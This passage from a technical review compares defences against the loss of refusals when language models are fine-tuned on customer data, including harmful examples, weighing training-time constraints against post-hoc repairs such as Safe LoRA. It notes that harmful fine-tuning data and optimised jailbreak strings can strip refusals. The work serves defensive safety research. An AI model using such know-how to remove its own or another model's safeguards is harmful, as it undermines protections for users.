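Compensation could either increase or reduce the damage to refusals on harmful prompts outside the probe set. In the main illustration, the constrained model moves the open weight by 1.5 instead of 1, which does more damage to any refusals that also depend on that weight. With off-diagonal entries of −1.5, it moves the weight by only 0.25 and does less damage to them. The algebra doesn't establish which case is typical.

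Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data make a training-time constraint less effective. They are part of the loss, so the optimiser updates the model to fit them in whatever directions the constraint still allows, just as it does with the mathematics problems. Projection after training removes part of what the model learned from them, and no further training follows in which the optimiser could compensate. With the same projector, the constraint could therefore give higher accuracy while the repair gives a lower harmful score.

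### Why deep networks offer no guarantee

For any loss function, the best model that satisfies the constraint has a training loss at least as low as the projected model's, because the projected model also satisfies the constraint. But gradient descent may not find that best model. A deep network's loss has many minima, the product BA makes the problem non-convex even where the loss in W is simple, and the customer pays for a limited number of epochs. Unconstrained training might pass through a region that the constraint excludes and reach a solution that, even after projection, is better than the one constrained training finds. A lower training loss also need not mean higher test accuracy.

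H also changes as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use curvature to explain how models lose refusals. For a small update Δθ, they approximate the loss of safety as ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in the weights. They assume that a few directions dominate F and that the task's first gradients lie outside them. Training still drifts into these sensitive directions if the curvature of the task loss couples them to the gradients. They prove that, early in training, the drift grows at least with the square of training time t, and the loss of safety at least with t⁴. At the t⁴ rate, doubling the training time would multiply the loss of safety by 16.

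The two-weight example with the original H reproduces this if w* = (1, −0.5). The first gradient step moves only the first weight. As that weight grows, the off-diagonal term starts to move the second weight, which shifts by about −0.75t² after a short time t. A safety loss proportional to the square of that shift therefore grows as t⁴.

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and similar defences address only the starting point of a problem that changes during fine-tuning. That seems too strong for a hard projector. If the developer projects at every step, or once at the end, the second weight stays at zero whatever the curvature of the loss. However, the sensitive directions can change, because F describes the aligned model and the approximation holds only near that model. A projector computed from the aligned model then protects directions that used to matter, whether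 the developer applies it early or late.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but concentrates curvature in late MLP modules, the feed-forward blocks near the output, which disrupts the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. If so, preserving the features that identify harmful prompts would not be enough to preserve the refusal.

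### Testing for a safety subspace

The argument so far relies on the assumption that some set of directions carries safety and can be protected without losing much task performance. Subspace methods also rely on it, whether they constrain training or repair the model afterward. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

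Some candidate subspaces came from the strongest output directions of the alignment direction V. Others came from a version of the base model fine-tuned only on BeaverTails answers labelled safe. The controls were random selections of directions from the same matrices, and directions from random matrices.

In the first experiment they fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems from the MetaMathQA set and on 4,000 harmful BeaverTails examples. They then kept only the part of each update that lay inside a candidate subspace. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and GSM8K measured accuracy. If V's strongest directions are the safe ones, keeping them should preserve the mathematics and discard much of the harm. These are the scores after keeping half of the directions:

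| Model | GSM8K accuracy, aligned → fine-tuned | Alignment half | Random half | Harmfulness, aligned → fine-tuned | Alignment half | Random half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
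| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

In all five models, the alignment half preserved more harm than the random half. It also preserved slightly more accuracy, though each accuracy gap, taken individually, could be due to chance. Update size doesn't explain the pattern, because both halves retained about the same share of the update's squared length, whether the update was harmful or useful. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that V's strongest directions are simply those in which any update strongly affects behaviour. This poses a problem for Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, which favour the part of an update that lies along the alignment direction.

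The second experiment used a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. Ponkshe and colleagues say they removed the strongest alignment directions this time, and report that harmfulness fell about as fast as under random removal while accuracy fell faster. But their results table is labelled as keeping those directions, and its scores rise with the number of directions, which also fits keeping them. If the directions were kept, the alignment half and the random half both gave Llama-2 7B an accuracy of 25% and a harmfulness of 2.15, compared with 30% and 3.08 before projection. The subspace does not separate harm from usefulness under either reading.

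A third experiment tested whether safety has its own subspace anywhere in the weights by measuring how much the main directions of different updates overlap. The measure runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should share it, since one builds refusals and the other destroys them. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but the harmful and useful updates overlapped most. A possible reason unrelated to safety is that these two updates start from the same checkpoint and follow the same short recipe, while the alignment update comes from the vendor's much longer training. With the safety-tuned models, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

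The last experiment compared activations on mathematics prompts with activations on two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts per set. Activations for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. This is weaker evidence than the weight experiments, because two sets of points can span the same plane and still lie on opposite sides of a line through it. The classifier used in developing SaLoRA could identify harmful prompts from their activations. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusals in a given model, and deny only that such directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

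Several checks support the weight results. In two Qwen models, projection left general knowledge almost unchanged and did not make the models refuse harmless requests more often, so neither lost ability nor blanket refusal explains the harmfulness scores. The pattern also held in a model safety-tuned with a different algorithm, and when projection was applied to one layer at a time.

Ponkshe and colleagues write that safety gains come with a proportional loss of accuracy, but they applied all their projections after training, so they have shown this only for post-hoc repair. With a constraint during training, the model could recover some of that accuracy by learning the task through the directions left open, but it could also learn some of the harmful behavior through them.

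They also updated every weight, whereas the methods compared here mostly use LoRA, and this difference may matter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained already aligned models to refuse, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts and safe replies. For Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 40.1% to 7.8%, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. They then compared the main input directions of the update with those of the original weights. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

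A similarity below 0.1 is roughly what we would expect from unrelated directions in layers this wide, so LoRA can evidently add refusals without disturbing the model's main directions. But Mou and colleagues compared the safety update with the original weights, not with the update from a later task, so their result doesn't show that the added refusals would survive training on a later task.

### AsFT's measurements

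The geometric argument for AsFT seems to support the opposite conclusion. It starts from the cosines mentioned earlier between updates and the alignment direction, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁴ for harmful updates and 8 × 10⁻³ for random ones. Yang and colleagues averaged the harmful figure over fine-tuning runs on 10 to 500 examples. They conclude that harmful updates are exceptionally close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, and that this direction therefore encodes safety.

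Both numbers are close to zero, as expected in a space with so many dimensions. Two unrelated directions in a space of n weights typically have a cosine of around 1/√n, which is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and smaller for many matrices together. The harmful updates are therefore not unusually perpendicular to the alignment direction, but the cosine for the random directions is far too large. Either the random directions shared some structure with the alignment direction, or the calculation averaged cosines over smaller pieces of the weights. Yang and colleagues also computed updates from benign data, but their table gives no cosine for them. If benign updates are just as perpendicular, this property is not specific to harmful updates.

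They also measured how far they could push the weights in each direction before the model became unsafe:

| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

These gaps are large and appear in three model families, so refusals clearly depend on the direction of a change as well as its size. But the harmful direction comes from training on harmful answers, so we would expect moving along it to be unsafe. AsFT penalises changes in every direction perpendicular to the alignment direction, a far larger set than the harmful direction alone. Yang and colleagues start from earlier work which found that models stay safe under moderate changes in random directions, and almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular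 to the alignment direction. So most of the changes AsFT penalises are probably harmless, and only a small part of them are dangerous.

The two sets of measurements are compatible because a cosine compares two whole updates as single long vectors, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared the subspaces that the updates span. For example, the matrices [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, −1]] have a cosine of zero, but their columns span the same plane. A harmful update can likewise be perpendicular to the alignment direction and still use the same output directions.

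The disagreement is over what the alignment direction is good for. Yang and colleagues treat it as an anchor for safety, but they show only that moving along it is safer than moving along a direction chosen for harm. Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with an equal number of random directions and found that it preserved more of the harm. Their comparison is more informative about any method that keeps the part of an update lying in V's strongest directions. It is less relevant to AsFT, whose penalty may in practice just limit the size of the update, and it doesn't address whether the harmful direction is as sharp as the tolerance figures suggest.

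## Results reported by the authors of training-time methods

Most of the practical evidence for constraining the update during training consists of benchmark scores published by the people who designed the constraints. The SaLoRA, AsFT and GuardSpace papers all compare their methods with the same post-hoc repair, Safe LoRA, so their results are the most direct evidence on whether constraints work better than repair. Three newer methods, SafeGrad, SPF and SPARD, correct the model at each training step. Their results mainly show how well a constraint can perform, not whether it beats repair.

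### SaLoRA after benign fine-tuning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four aligned models on Alpaca for one epoch, with adapters of rank 16 and rank 32. They built SaLoRA's fixed matrix from 70% of the AdvBench prompts and tested on the other 30%, about 156 prompts. The judge was Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers at rank 16 and then at rank 32:

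| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | LoRA + reminder | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | SaLoRA + reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 11.7 / 9.4 | 15.7 / 14.5 | 3.5 / 4.4 | 1.4 / 2.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 / 13.8 | 7.8 / 5.8 | 10.1 / 9.4 | 2.9 / 3.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 10.3 / 7.8 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 2.9 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 1.4 |
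| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 79.6 / 72.2 | 63.0 / 66.7 | 31.7 / 36.5 | 15.7 / 10.7 |

SaLoRA has the lower rate in all eight comparisons with Safe LoRA. Each gap is at least about twice its standard error, so each at least roughly meets the usual threshold for statistical significance on its own.

Li and colleagues call four of their baselines "post-hoc", but only Safe LoRA edits the weights of the finished model. Self-Reminder (listed as "reminder" in the table) adds a safety prompt to the user's request. InferAligner alters the activations while the model is answering, and Vaccine changes how the model trains before the customer's fine-tuning job begins. With Vaccine, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to about 40% of the prompts, compared with about 10% after plain LoRA. Li and colleagues suspect that they gave Vaccine too few alignment examples (about 300).

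The reminder required no training and did better than Safe LoRA on both Llama-2 models, but worse on Llama-3.1 and Mistral. It also combined well with SaLoRA. On Mistral, the reminder made almost no difference after plain LoRA, but it cut SaLoRA's rate from 31.7% to 15.7% at rank 16 and from 36.5% to 10.7% at rank 32. Plausibly, a reminder helps only if the model can still refuse. The comparison doesn't include Safe LoRA with the reminder, so we can't tell whether a repaired model would have benefited as much.

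Mistral gave unsafe answers to 47.8% of the prompts before fine-tuning and to fewer after fine-tuning with SaLoRA. This is odd because SaLoRA is meant to preserve refusals, not add them. Li and colleagues guess that the safety features gained influence as fine-tuning weakened other features, but they did not test this.

The test somewhat favours SaLoRA, because SaLoRA's fixed matrix comes from prompts in the same collection as the test prompts, while Safe LoRA uses no prompts. Li and colleagues also tried a jailbreak, adding to each AdvBench prompt a 128-token string optimised to break refusals in other models. On Llama-3.1-8B, SaLoRA again did better than Safe LoRA and stayed close to the original model.

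For accuracy they ran a separate experiment, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 commonsense questions and testing it on eight commonsense benchmarks. SaLoRA appears to learn the task better than plain LoRA:

| Rank | Average accuracy, LoRA | Average accuracy, SaLoRA | LoRA without HellaSwag | SaLoRA without HellaSwag | Unsafe answers, LoRA | Unsafe answers, SaLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
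| 16 | 59.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.8 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 8.5% | 0.7% |

Much of the gain comes from one benchmark, HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene. SaLoRA scores 16 to 23 points higher than LoRA on it. Over the other seven benchmarks the two are close, with LoRA slightly ahead at rank 32. (The eight scores listed for LoRA at rank 64 average 62.3, not 62.8.) PiSSA, a LoRA variant with different starting values and no safety component, matches SaLoRA's average of 65.9 at rank 64.

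The accuracy results are good evidence that SaLoRA's training-time constraint reduces accuracy only slightly. But the accuracy table compares SaLoRA only with LoRA and its variants, not with Safe LoRA, the post-hoc repair. As a result, no setting in these tables has both harmfulness and accuracy results for both methods.

### AsFT with 10% harmful data

Yang and colleagues reported both outcomes and made the problem harder by mixing harmful examples into the training data. The default set has 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful (p = 0.1). They trained rank-8 adapters for 10 epochs and scored the answers with the BeaverTails moderation model. A second judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave very similar results.

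The tasks were SST-2 (deciding whether a film review is positive), AGNEWS (sorting news stories by topic), GSM8K and AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions). Each cell gives HS and then FA:

| Model and task | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 48.0 / 94.5 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, AGNEWS | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
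| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 20.4 / 49.8 | 5.2 / 54.7 | 3.2 / 58.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, AGNEWS | 73.6 / 90.3 | 26.4 / 87.8 | 15.2 / 92.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B, AGNEWS | 49.2 / 90.3 | 8.4 / 85.5 | 5.2 / 87.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AGNEWS | 32.0 / 88.3 | 8.4 / 84.7 | 6.0 / 86.6 |

AsFT has a lower harmful score and higher accuracy than Safe LoRA in every row. Averaged over the four Llama-2 tasks, its harmful score is 7.6 points lower and its accuracy is 3.4 points higher, as stated in the paper's abstract.

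AsFT's advantage over Safe LoRA is uneven. GSM8K accounts for about 70% of the 7.6-point average, and without it the average gap is 2.9 points. Nearly all the harmful scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests a test set of 250 prompts. On AGNEWS, Llama-2 would then have given 14 unsafe answers with Safe LoRA and 10 with AsFT, and on AlpacaEval, 13 and 8. Neither gap is large enough by itself to rule out chance, and nor are the gaps for Qwen-2 and Gemma-2. The GSM8K and Llama-3 gaps are far too large to be chance, and the SST-2 gap is barely statistically significant.

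Still, seven wins out of seven is informative even when most of them are narrow. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all seven about once in 64 tries. (The rows share test prompts, so they aren't fully independent, and the true odds are somewhat less impressive.)

GSM8K accuracies mostly come in steps of 0.2, which suggests 500 test problems, so the gap between 26.0 and 23.6 would be 12 problems, which is less than one standard error. I would put more weight on AGNEWS and SST-2, where Safe LoRA scores 2.5 to 5.3 points below plain LoRA. AsFT scores at most 2.4 points below plain LoRA on these datasets, and 2.0 points above it on Llama-3.

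The other defences compared with AsFT add safety data. One of these, Lisa, alternates between the customer's examples and safety examples while penalising drift. When it started from the aligned model, Lisa had a slightly lower HS than AsFT on SST-2 (5.6 against 6.0) and about the same accuracy. On GSM8K, its HS of 16.0 was close to AsFT's, but it solved only 19.4% of the problems.

### GuardSpace in the same setting

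Zhang, Yang and colleagues adopted AsFT's experimental setting for GuardSpace, including the 1,000 examples and p = 0.1. The judge was again the BeaverTails moderation model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat they report:

| Method | SST-2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 / 28.9 | 2.4 / 64.7 | 2.4 / 13.8 | 2.40 / 35.80 |
| Plain LoRA | 48.0 / 94.5 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 40.53 / 67.53 |
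| Safe LoRA | 11.2 / 89.2 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 17.60 / 64.68 |
| AsFT | 6.0 / 93.3 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 8.13 / 67.87 |
| GuardSpace | 1.2 / 95.6 | 2.4 / 85.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 | 2.40 / 69.75 |

GuardSpace's average HS equals that of the untouched aligned model, and its accuracy is higher than that of unconstrained training. On SST-2 its HS is lower than the aligned model's. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the projector, but the difference is three unsafe answers against six, which is too small to need an explanation.

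The rows for plain LoRA, Safe LoRA, AsFT and the four other defences that both papers tested match AsFT's published results to the last decimal place. Ten epochs of fresh training would not reproduce all those scores exactly, so these rows are almost certainly the same measurements printed twice. The two papers' reports that Safe LoRA leaves Llama-2 with an HS of 36.0 on GSM8K therefore count as a single finding.

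Zhang, Yang and colleagues then compared three models on GSM8K:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 / 13.8 | 4.8 / 49.0 | 2.0 / 77.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 56.0 / 23.8 | 30.0 / 66.4 | 50.0 / 69.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0 / 23.6 | 10.4 / 50.4 | 6.0 / 77.0 |
| AsFT | 14.4 / 26.0 | 7.2 / 63.4 | 4.8 / 74.2 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 / 28.0 | 3.2 / 65.4 | 2.8 / 70.2 |

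Gemma-2-9B is the exception. Safe LoRA keeps a math accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 70.2% for GuardSpace, but its harmful score is 6.0, compared with 2.8 for GuardSpace. The accuracy gap is about two and a half standard errors if the test has 500 problems. The safety gap, 15 unsafe answers against 7, is less certain. A customer who cares about mathematics would have reason to prefer Safe LoRA, the post-hoc repair.

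The first two rows show why this happens. Gemma-2-9B could already do GSM8K, and plain fine-tuning lowered its score from 77.2% to 69.8%. Safe LoRA scored 77.0%, nearly the same as the original model. GuardSpace scored 70.2%, nearly the same as plain fine-tuning, so its constraint let the model learn the task data faithfully, including whatever was harming its mathematics. Not fine-tuning at all gave better results than any of the defences on both measures.

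Safe LoRA had much the same effect on Qwen-2, where it counts as a failure. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 49.0% to 66.4%, and Safe LoRA kept only 1.4 of those 17.4 points. In both models, the repair looks a lot like removing most of the adapter, which is what the arithmetic of its approximate projector would lead us to expect if alignment spread its changes over many directions. On Llama-2, by contrast, Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the accuracy gain but left more than half of the damage to refusals. So it did not both keep the new skill and remove the harm, as a repair should, in any of the three models. This could be due to the method, the settings used for it as a baseline, or both.

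SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, also did well on Gemma-2, with the same HS as GuardSpace (2.8) and an accuracy of 76.2%.

In an ablation on Llama-2 and GSM8K, most of GuardSpace's safety benefit came from the projector. Removing it raised HS from 3.6 to 52.0, close to plain LoRA. Removing the special starting values raised HS only to 5.2 and lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 26.2%. GuardSpace also had a lower HS and a higher accuracy than AsFT whether the projector was built with probe prompts from AdvBench, OR-Bench, the default set or a mixture of the three.

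GuardSpace's tables omit SaLoRA. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce it and left it out because its results were "consistently below all the reported baseline methods", but they give no numbers. If that is right, SaLoRA did worse here than Safe LoRA, which it beat in all eight comparisons in its own paper. The training data may explain the difference. Li and colleagues trained SaLoRA on benign data, whereas one example in ten is harmful here. SaLoRA leaves most output directions open, so the optimiser can still fit the harmful answers. The reproduction could also have gone wrong, and readers can't tell which explanation is right without the scores.

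### Methods that correct every gradient step

SaLoRA, AsFT and GuardSpace fix their protected directions before training starts. The newer methods recompute them as the model changes, which should help if the sensitive directions move.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use what they call gradient surgery. At each step they compute the gradient g_t of the customer's task and the gradient g_s of a safety loss on a small set of harmful prompts. If the two conflict, meaning that g_t · g_s < 0, they remove the conflicting part,

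g_t′ = g_t − (g_t · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s,

and then update the model with g_t′ + ρg_s, where ρ is 1 by default. The safety loss measures how far the model's whole probability distribution over next tokens has moved from the original aligned model's distribution on those prompts. SafeGrad therefore does more than block harmful movement, because the second term actively pulls the model back.

The experiments used 1,000 training examples, 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts and Llama-Guard-3-8B as judge. None of the five baselines edits the weights after training. The nearest thing to a post-hoc defence is PTST, which fine-tunes without a safety prompt and adds one when the model is in use. The figures below are for Gemma-3-4B, averaged over five harmful ratios from 0.05 to 0.25:

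| Task | Plain LoRA | PTST | SafeGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 49.4 / 94.3 | 11.7 / 93.4 | 4.0 / 93.7 |
| AGNEWS | 42.0 / 86.7 | 14.6 / 83.1 | 3.9 / 85.9 |
| GSM8K | 33.2 / 60.0 | 6.8 / 57.4 | 3.8 / 66.2 |

With 1,000 prompts, all three gaps between SafeGrad and PTST are larger than chance would produce. On SST-2, the ranking also held for Llama-3-8B (2.9 against 16.3) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.8 against 9.8), with accuracies within about half a point. The higher accuracy on GSM8K would be expected if Gemma-3-4B, like its larger predecessor, loses mathematical skill when trained on GSM8K, because a method that keeps the model closer to the original would then score better.

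Both the surgery and the choice of safety loss reduced HS substantially. At p = 0.2 on SST-2, mixing safety examples into the training data gave an HS of 32.7, surgery with an ordinary refusal loss gave 11.7, and surgery with the distribution-matching loss gave 4.4. The choice of loss mattered most when safety examples were scarce. With only ten of them, HS was 4.6 with the distribution-matching loss and 31.5 with the ordinary one. The full method used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory for a 1,000-step job, against 7.3 for plain fine-tuning, which is a much larger overhead than SaLoRA's.

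Zhang, Ma and colleagues based safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) on their finding that safety gradients occupy few dimensions. SPF computes the safety gradient from a single example, which pairs a request to bypass safety checks with a refusal. When that gradient conflicts with the task gradient, SPF removes the safety gradient's strongest output directions in each weight matrix (about ten are enough) from the task update. Unlike SafeGrad, it never adds a safety gradient to the update.

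After five epochs on 100 purely harmful examples, SPF returned all three test models almost exactly to their starting point. The scores are attack success rates on HEx-PHI. The last column is DeepAlign, another training-time defence, which also trains on safety examples:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | SPF | DeepAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
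| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | 8.9% |

The DeepAlign figures come from a different table in the same paper, but the scores for plain fine-tuning agree between the two tables, so the comparison looks fair. SPF does better on Llama and worse on Mistral and Qwen, which makes sense for a method that only prevents damage. Mistral and Qwen were not very safe to begin with, and a defence that trains on refusals can make them safer, while SPF can do little more than preserve the safety they had.

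On benign data, however, SPF made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning. After training on GSM8K, Mistral's attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, and Qwen's fell from 12.1% to 0.3%. A likely explanation is that SPF keeps any task step that happens to reduce the safety loss and removes the harmful part of any step that would raise it, so incidental safety gains add up over many steps. Purely harmful data produces few such gains. With SPF, Llama solved 84.7% of the GSM8K problems, against 84.9% with plain fine-tuning, and every model's accuracy was within half a point of plain fine-tuning for both mathematics and database code.

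Results for the two gradient methods differ somewhat on benign data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that the safety gradient mostly opposes the gradients for mathematics and code. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.02 on harmless data, which means no conflict on average, and −0.16 when all the data are harmful. The difference may come from the tasks or the choice of safety examples. Many individual steps can also have a negative cosine even when the average is near zero, and both methods act on those steps.

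Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, work with the weights instead of the gradient. After each ordinary task step, they check the model's loss L on a batch of safe examples. If L is above a threshold τ, typically the aligned model's own loss, they move the weights by

−((L − τ) / ‖g_s‖²) g_s,

with a cap on the size of the move. To a first approximation this is the shortest step that brings the loss back to τ. It amounts to a small repair after every update, with more task training in between, which is the arrangement that let post-hoc projection catch up with constrained training in the two-weight example.

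Chen and colleagues tested SPARD with two aligned models on GSM8K and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, under four kinds of harmful data. They report that it had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, with high task accuracy. With 10% harmful data mixed into GSM8K, the attack success rate was 68.8% when the safe examples had little in common with the customer's data and 11.4% when they were fairly similar. It rose again to 16.6% when they were nearly identical, presumably because they then covered too few kinds of harm. The choice of safe examples alone therefore changed the rate by up to 57 points, which is more than any gap between a constraint and Safe LoRA in the tables above. A comparison involving methods that rely on safe examples could therefore have almost any result unless those examples are fixed.

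### How far the advantage over Safe LoRA extends

The SaLoRA, AsFT and GuardSpace papers contain 22 comparisons with Safe LoRA in their main settings, counting each combination of model, task and adapter rank once. The training-time method has the lower harmful score in all 22. Accuracy is available for 14, and the training-time method is more accurate in 12. The two exceptions are AsFT and GuardSpace on Gemma-2-9B with GSM8K. There are a few more exceptions outside the main settings. For instance, Safe LoRA had the lower harmful score by one answer when Yang and colleagues took their harmful examples from HarmBench.

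I find the direction of the result convincing, at least for Safe LoRA as these groups ran it. I am less sure about the size of the effect, since the gaps range from three unsafe answers to eighty.

The pattern doesn't support the general claim that training-time constraints work better than post-hoc repair, because Safe LoRA is the only weight-editing repair among the baselines. SafeMERGE, CSULoRA and Antidote are absent, though both Yang and colleagues and Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite Antidote. SafeMERGE replaces Safe LoRA's projection with a merge, and CSULoRA makes the projector well defined, so both change the step that seems to have failed on Qwen-2 and Llama-2.

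The 22 comparisons also do not isolate the effect of timing. Even AsFT and Safe LoRA, which nominally share a formula, differ in more than when they act. GuardSpace's ablation compares training with and without its projector, P. A cleaner test of timing, which nobody has reported, would train the adapter without constraints, multiply the finished product BA by the same P, and measure both scores.

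## Results reported by the authors of post-hoc methods

Training-time constraints had a lower harmful score than Safe LoRA in every main comparison run by the constraints' designers. If acting during training helps, constraints should also do well in tests run by the designers of post-hoc repairs. Two groups have run such tests: Huang and colleagues, who designed Antidote, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who designed CSULoRA. The designers of other repairs mostly compare their methods with other repairs or with defences that add safety examples to the fine-tuning data.

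### Safe LoRA's original results

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on the 330 HEx-PHI prompts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The main baselines are SafeInstr and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA). Both add safety examples to the training data. BEA also attaches a secret trigger to these examples, and the provider adds the same trigger to prompts when the model is in use.

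In their most realistic experiment, the models learned to summarise 1,000 dialogues while also training on 100 harmful examples. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the overlap with reference summaries, both in percent:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | SafeInstr | BEA | Safe LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.0 / 34.0 | 45.5 / 50.7 | 10.3 / 50.2 | 14.5 / 49.9 | 8.8 / 49.8 |
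| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.4 / 28.7 | 20.6 / 49.4 | 8.5 / 48.9 | 10.9 / 50.0 | 10.3 / 49.0 |
| Gemma | 2.1 / 32.4 | 93.3 / 50.0 | 90.6 / 50.5 | 50.0 / 49.3 | 32.4 / 46.5 |

On the two Llama models, Safe LoRA restored most of the refusals and kept nearly all of the summarising skill, but it did not clearly beat SafeInstr. Compared with SafeInstr, it allowed five fewer successful attacks on Llama-2 and six more on Llama-3, and chance could easily produce either difference. SafeInstr achieved these similar results with only ten safety examples. On Gemma, Safe LoRA did much better than both baselines, but the repaired model still complied with about a third of the harmful prompts.

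Safe LoRA looks much stronger after benign fine-tuning on Alpaca, where the attack success rate on Llama-2 was 86.7% with plain LoRA, 80.0% with SafeInstr and 6.7% with Safe LoRA. But SafeInstr's ten safety examples were now mixed with some 50,000 others, so its failure is weak evidence about the method. The 86.7% also overstates the damage, since the average harmfulness rating was only 2.25 out of 5. Many of the answers must have lacked a refusal phrase without being very harmful.

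In the third experiment, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on only 100 harmful examples, then projected every layer. The attack success rate was 3.03% both before fine-tuning and after the repair. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of 10, was 6.31 before and 6.34 after. Results were similar when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter. Since this data teaches no useful task, deleting the update would have worked just as well.

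### Antidote against two training-time defences

Huang and colleagues compared Antidote with Lisa, which penalises drift and also appears in AsFT's tests, and with LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal activations. Both restrain the model during training, without using a projector. The baselines do not include Safe LoRA.

The fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and training ran for 20 epochs. The BeaverTails moderation model judged answers to 1,000 prompts. Each cell gives HS and then FA:

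| Model and task | Plain LoRA | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 79.4 / 95.2 | 68.2 / 93.2 | 72.3 / 93.2 | 64.6 / 93.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, AGNEWS | 79.6 / 92.7 | 74.8 / 90.8 | 69.6 / 87.1 | 69.5 / 88.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 77.8 / 21.9 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 65.3 / 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 73.8 / 43.3 | 65.2 / 39.9 | 66.6 / 39.8 | 60.5 / 41.8 |
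| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 80.3 / 96.0 | 65.3 / 95.1 | 69.5 / 92.1 | 64.8 / 95.0 |
| Gemma-7B, SST-2 | 80.9 / 96.2 | 75.4 / 96.2 | 72.7 / 93.4 | 59.4 / 94.0 |

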